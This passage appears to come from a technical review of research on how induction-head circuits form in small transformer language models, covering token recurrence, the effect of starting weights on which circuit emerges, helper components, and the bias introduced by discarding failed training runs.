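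Tokens also have to recur often enough. On a mixed artificial task with 50,257 tokens, the loss of an ordinary model with 163 million parameters fell only from about 10.82 to 10.79 in 10,000 steps. After the researchers cut the vocabulary to 8,192, used larger batches and doubled the learning rate, the loss of a 98-million-parameter model fell from about 9.03 to 7.92. They attribute the first failure to tokens that rarely repeated, but they made three changes at once, so it is hard to say how much the vocabulary contributed.

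### What do the starting weights change?

In a two-layer model with one head per layer, only one pair of heads can form the circuit. With more heads per layer, the random seed can change which heads take part, and how many, without changing the circuit's basic design.

A third layer adds real alternatives. Musat and colleagues trained attention-only models with three layers and one head per layer, and varied how strongly two of the links between heads started out. One link lets the layer 1 head match the current token against what layer 0 recorded. The other lets the layer 2 head match it against what layer 1 recorded. Several thousand runs ended in one of three circuits:

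| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting weights that favoured this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | layer 1 | both links strong |
| layer 0 | layer 2 | 0-to-1 link strong, 1-to-2 link weaker |
| layer 1 | layer 2 | 1-to-2 link strong |

The first two rows are surprising because each circuit benefits from a strong link that it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 0 and 1 benefits from the 1-to-2 link, and the circuit in layers 0 and 2 benefits from the 0-to-1 link. Musat and colleagues explain this by which circuits can share a head. The first two circuits both need layer 0 to attend to the previous token, so they help each other. The third needs layer 1 to do this and competes with both. A strong 1-to-2 link strengthens the third circuit, which then inhibits the second and makes it easier for the first to form.

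These runs were far more constrained than ordinary training. The researchers fixed the value maps, set every other relevant starting weight to zero, and after each step removed any change outside seven chosen directions. To decide which circuit a run had learned, they kept one circuit at a time and picked the one that gave the lowest loss, so a mixture of two circuits would be recorded as just one of them. The experiment shows that starting weights can determine which circuit forms, but not how often this happens when all the weights are free to change.

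They also trained two five-layer models on a two-step version of induction, without these restrictions. If the context contains the pairs A B and B C, the answer to A can be C. The two models learned different circuits. One used layers 0, 2 and 3, and its last lookup compared positions instead of tokens. The other used layers 0, 1 and 2 and compared only tokens.

In both models, the expected components weren't enough on their own. The first model was 94 per cent accurate, but its four expected components alone reached only 59 per cent. Adding three helper components, which no textbook version of the circuit includes, raised this to 92 per cent. In the second model, adding one helper component raised accuracy from 72 to 84 per cent.

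#### What happens to the failed runs?

Varre and colleagues trained each set-up with five seeds and discarded every run with an induction accuracy of 95 per cent or less before counting resting heads. In the remaining runs, the first-layer heads typically attend to the previous token. Discarding the less accurate runs is a reasonable way to study successful models, but it can't show how often training produces the circuit, and it would remove a model that had learned a different, less accurate rule.

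The filter can also distort comparisons. If all five seeds succeed with eight heads but only two do with one head, the averages for the two set-ups come from different selections of starting weights. The researchers plot average accuracy separately and mark the set-ups where training failed, so readers can see where this might be a problem.

Similarly, Gonon and colleagues' claim that both roles always appear applies only to models that learned the task. Models trained with poor settings usually did not learn it.

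Maitra and colleagues report that ordinary attention learned induction in two of three seeds in a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters. If they had discarded failed runs, every remaining run would have shown the circuit.
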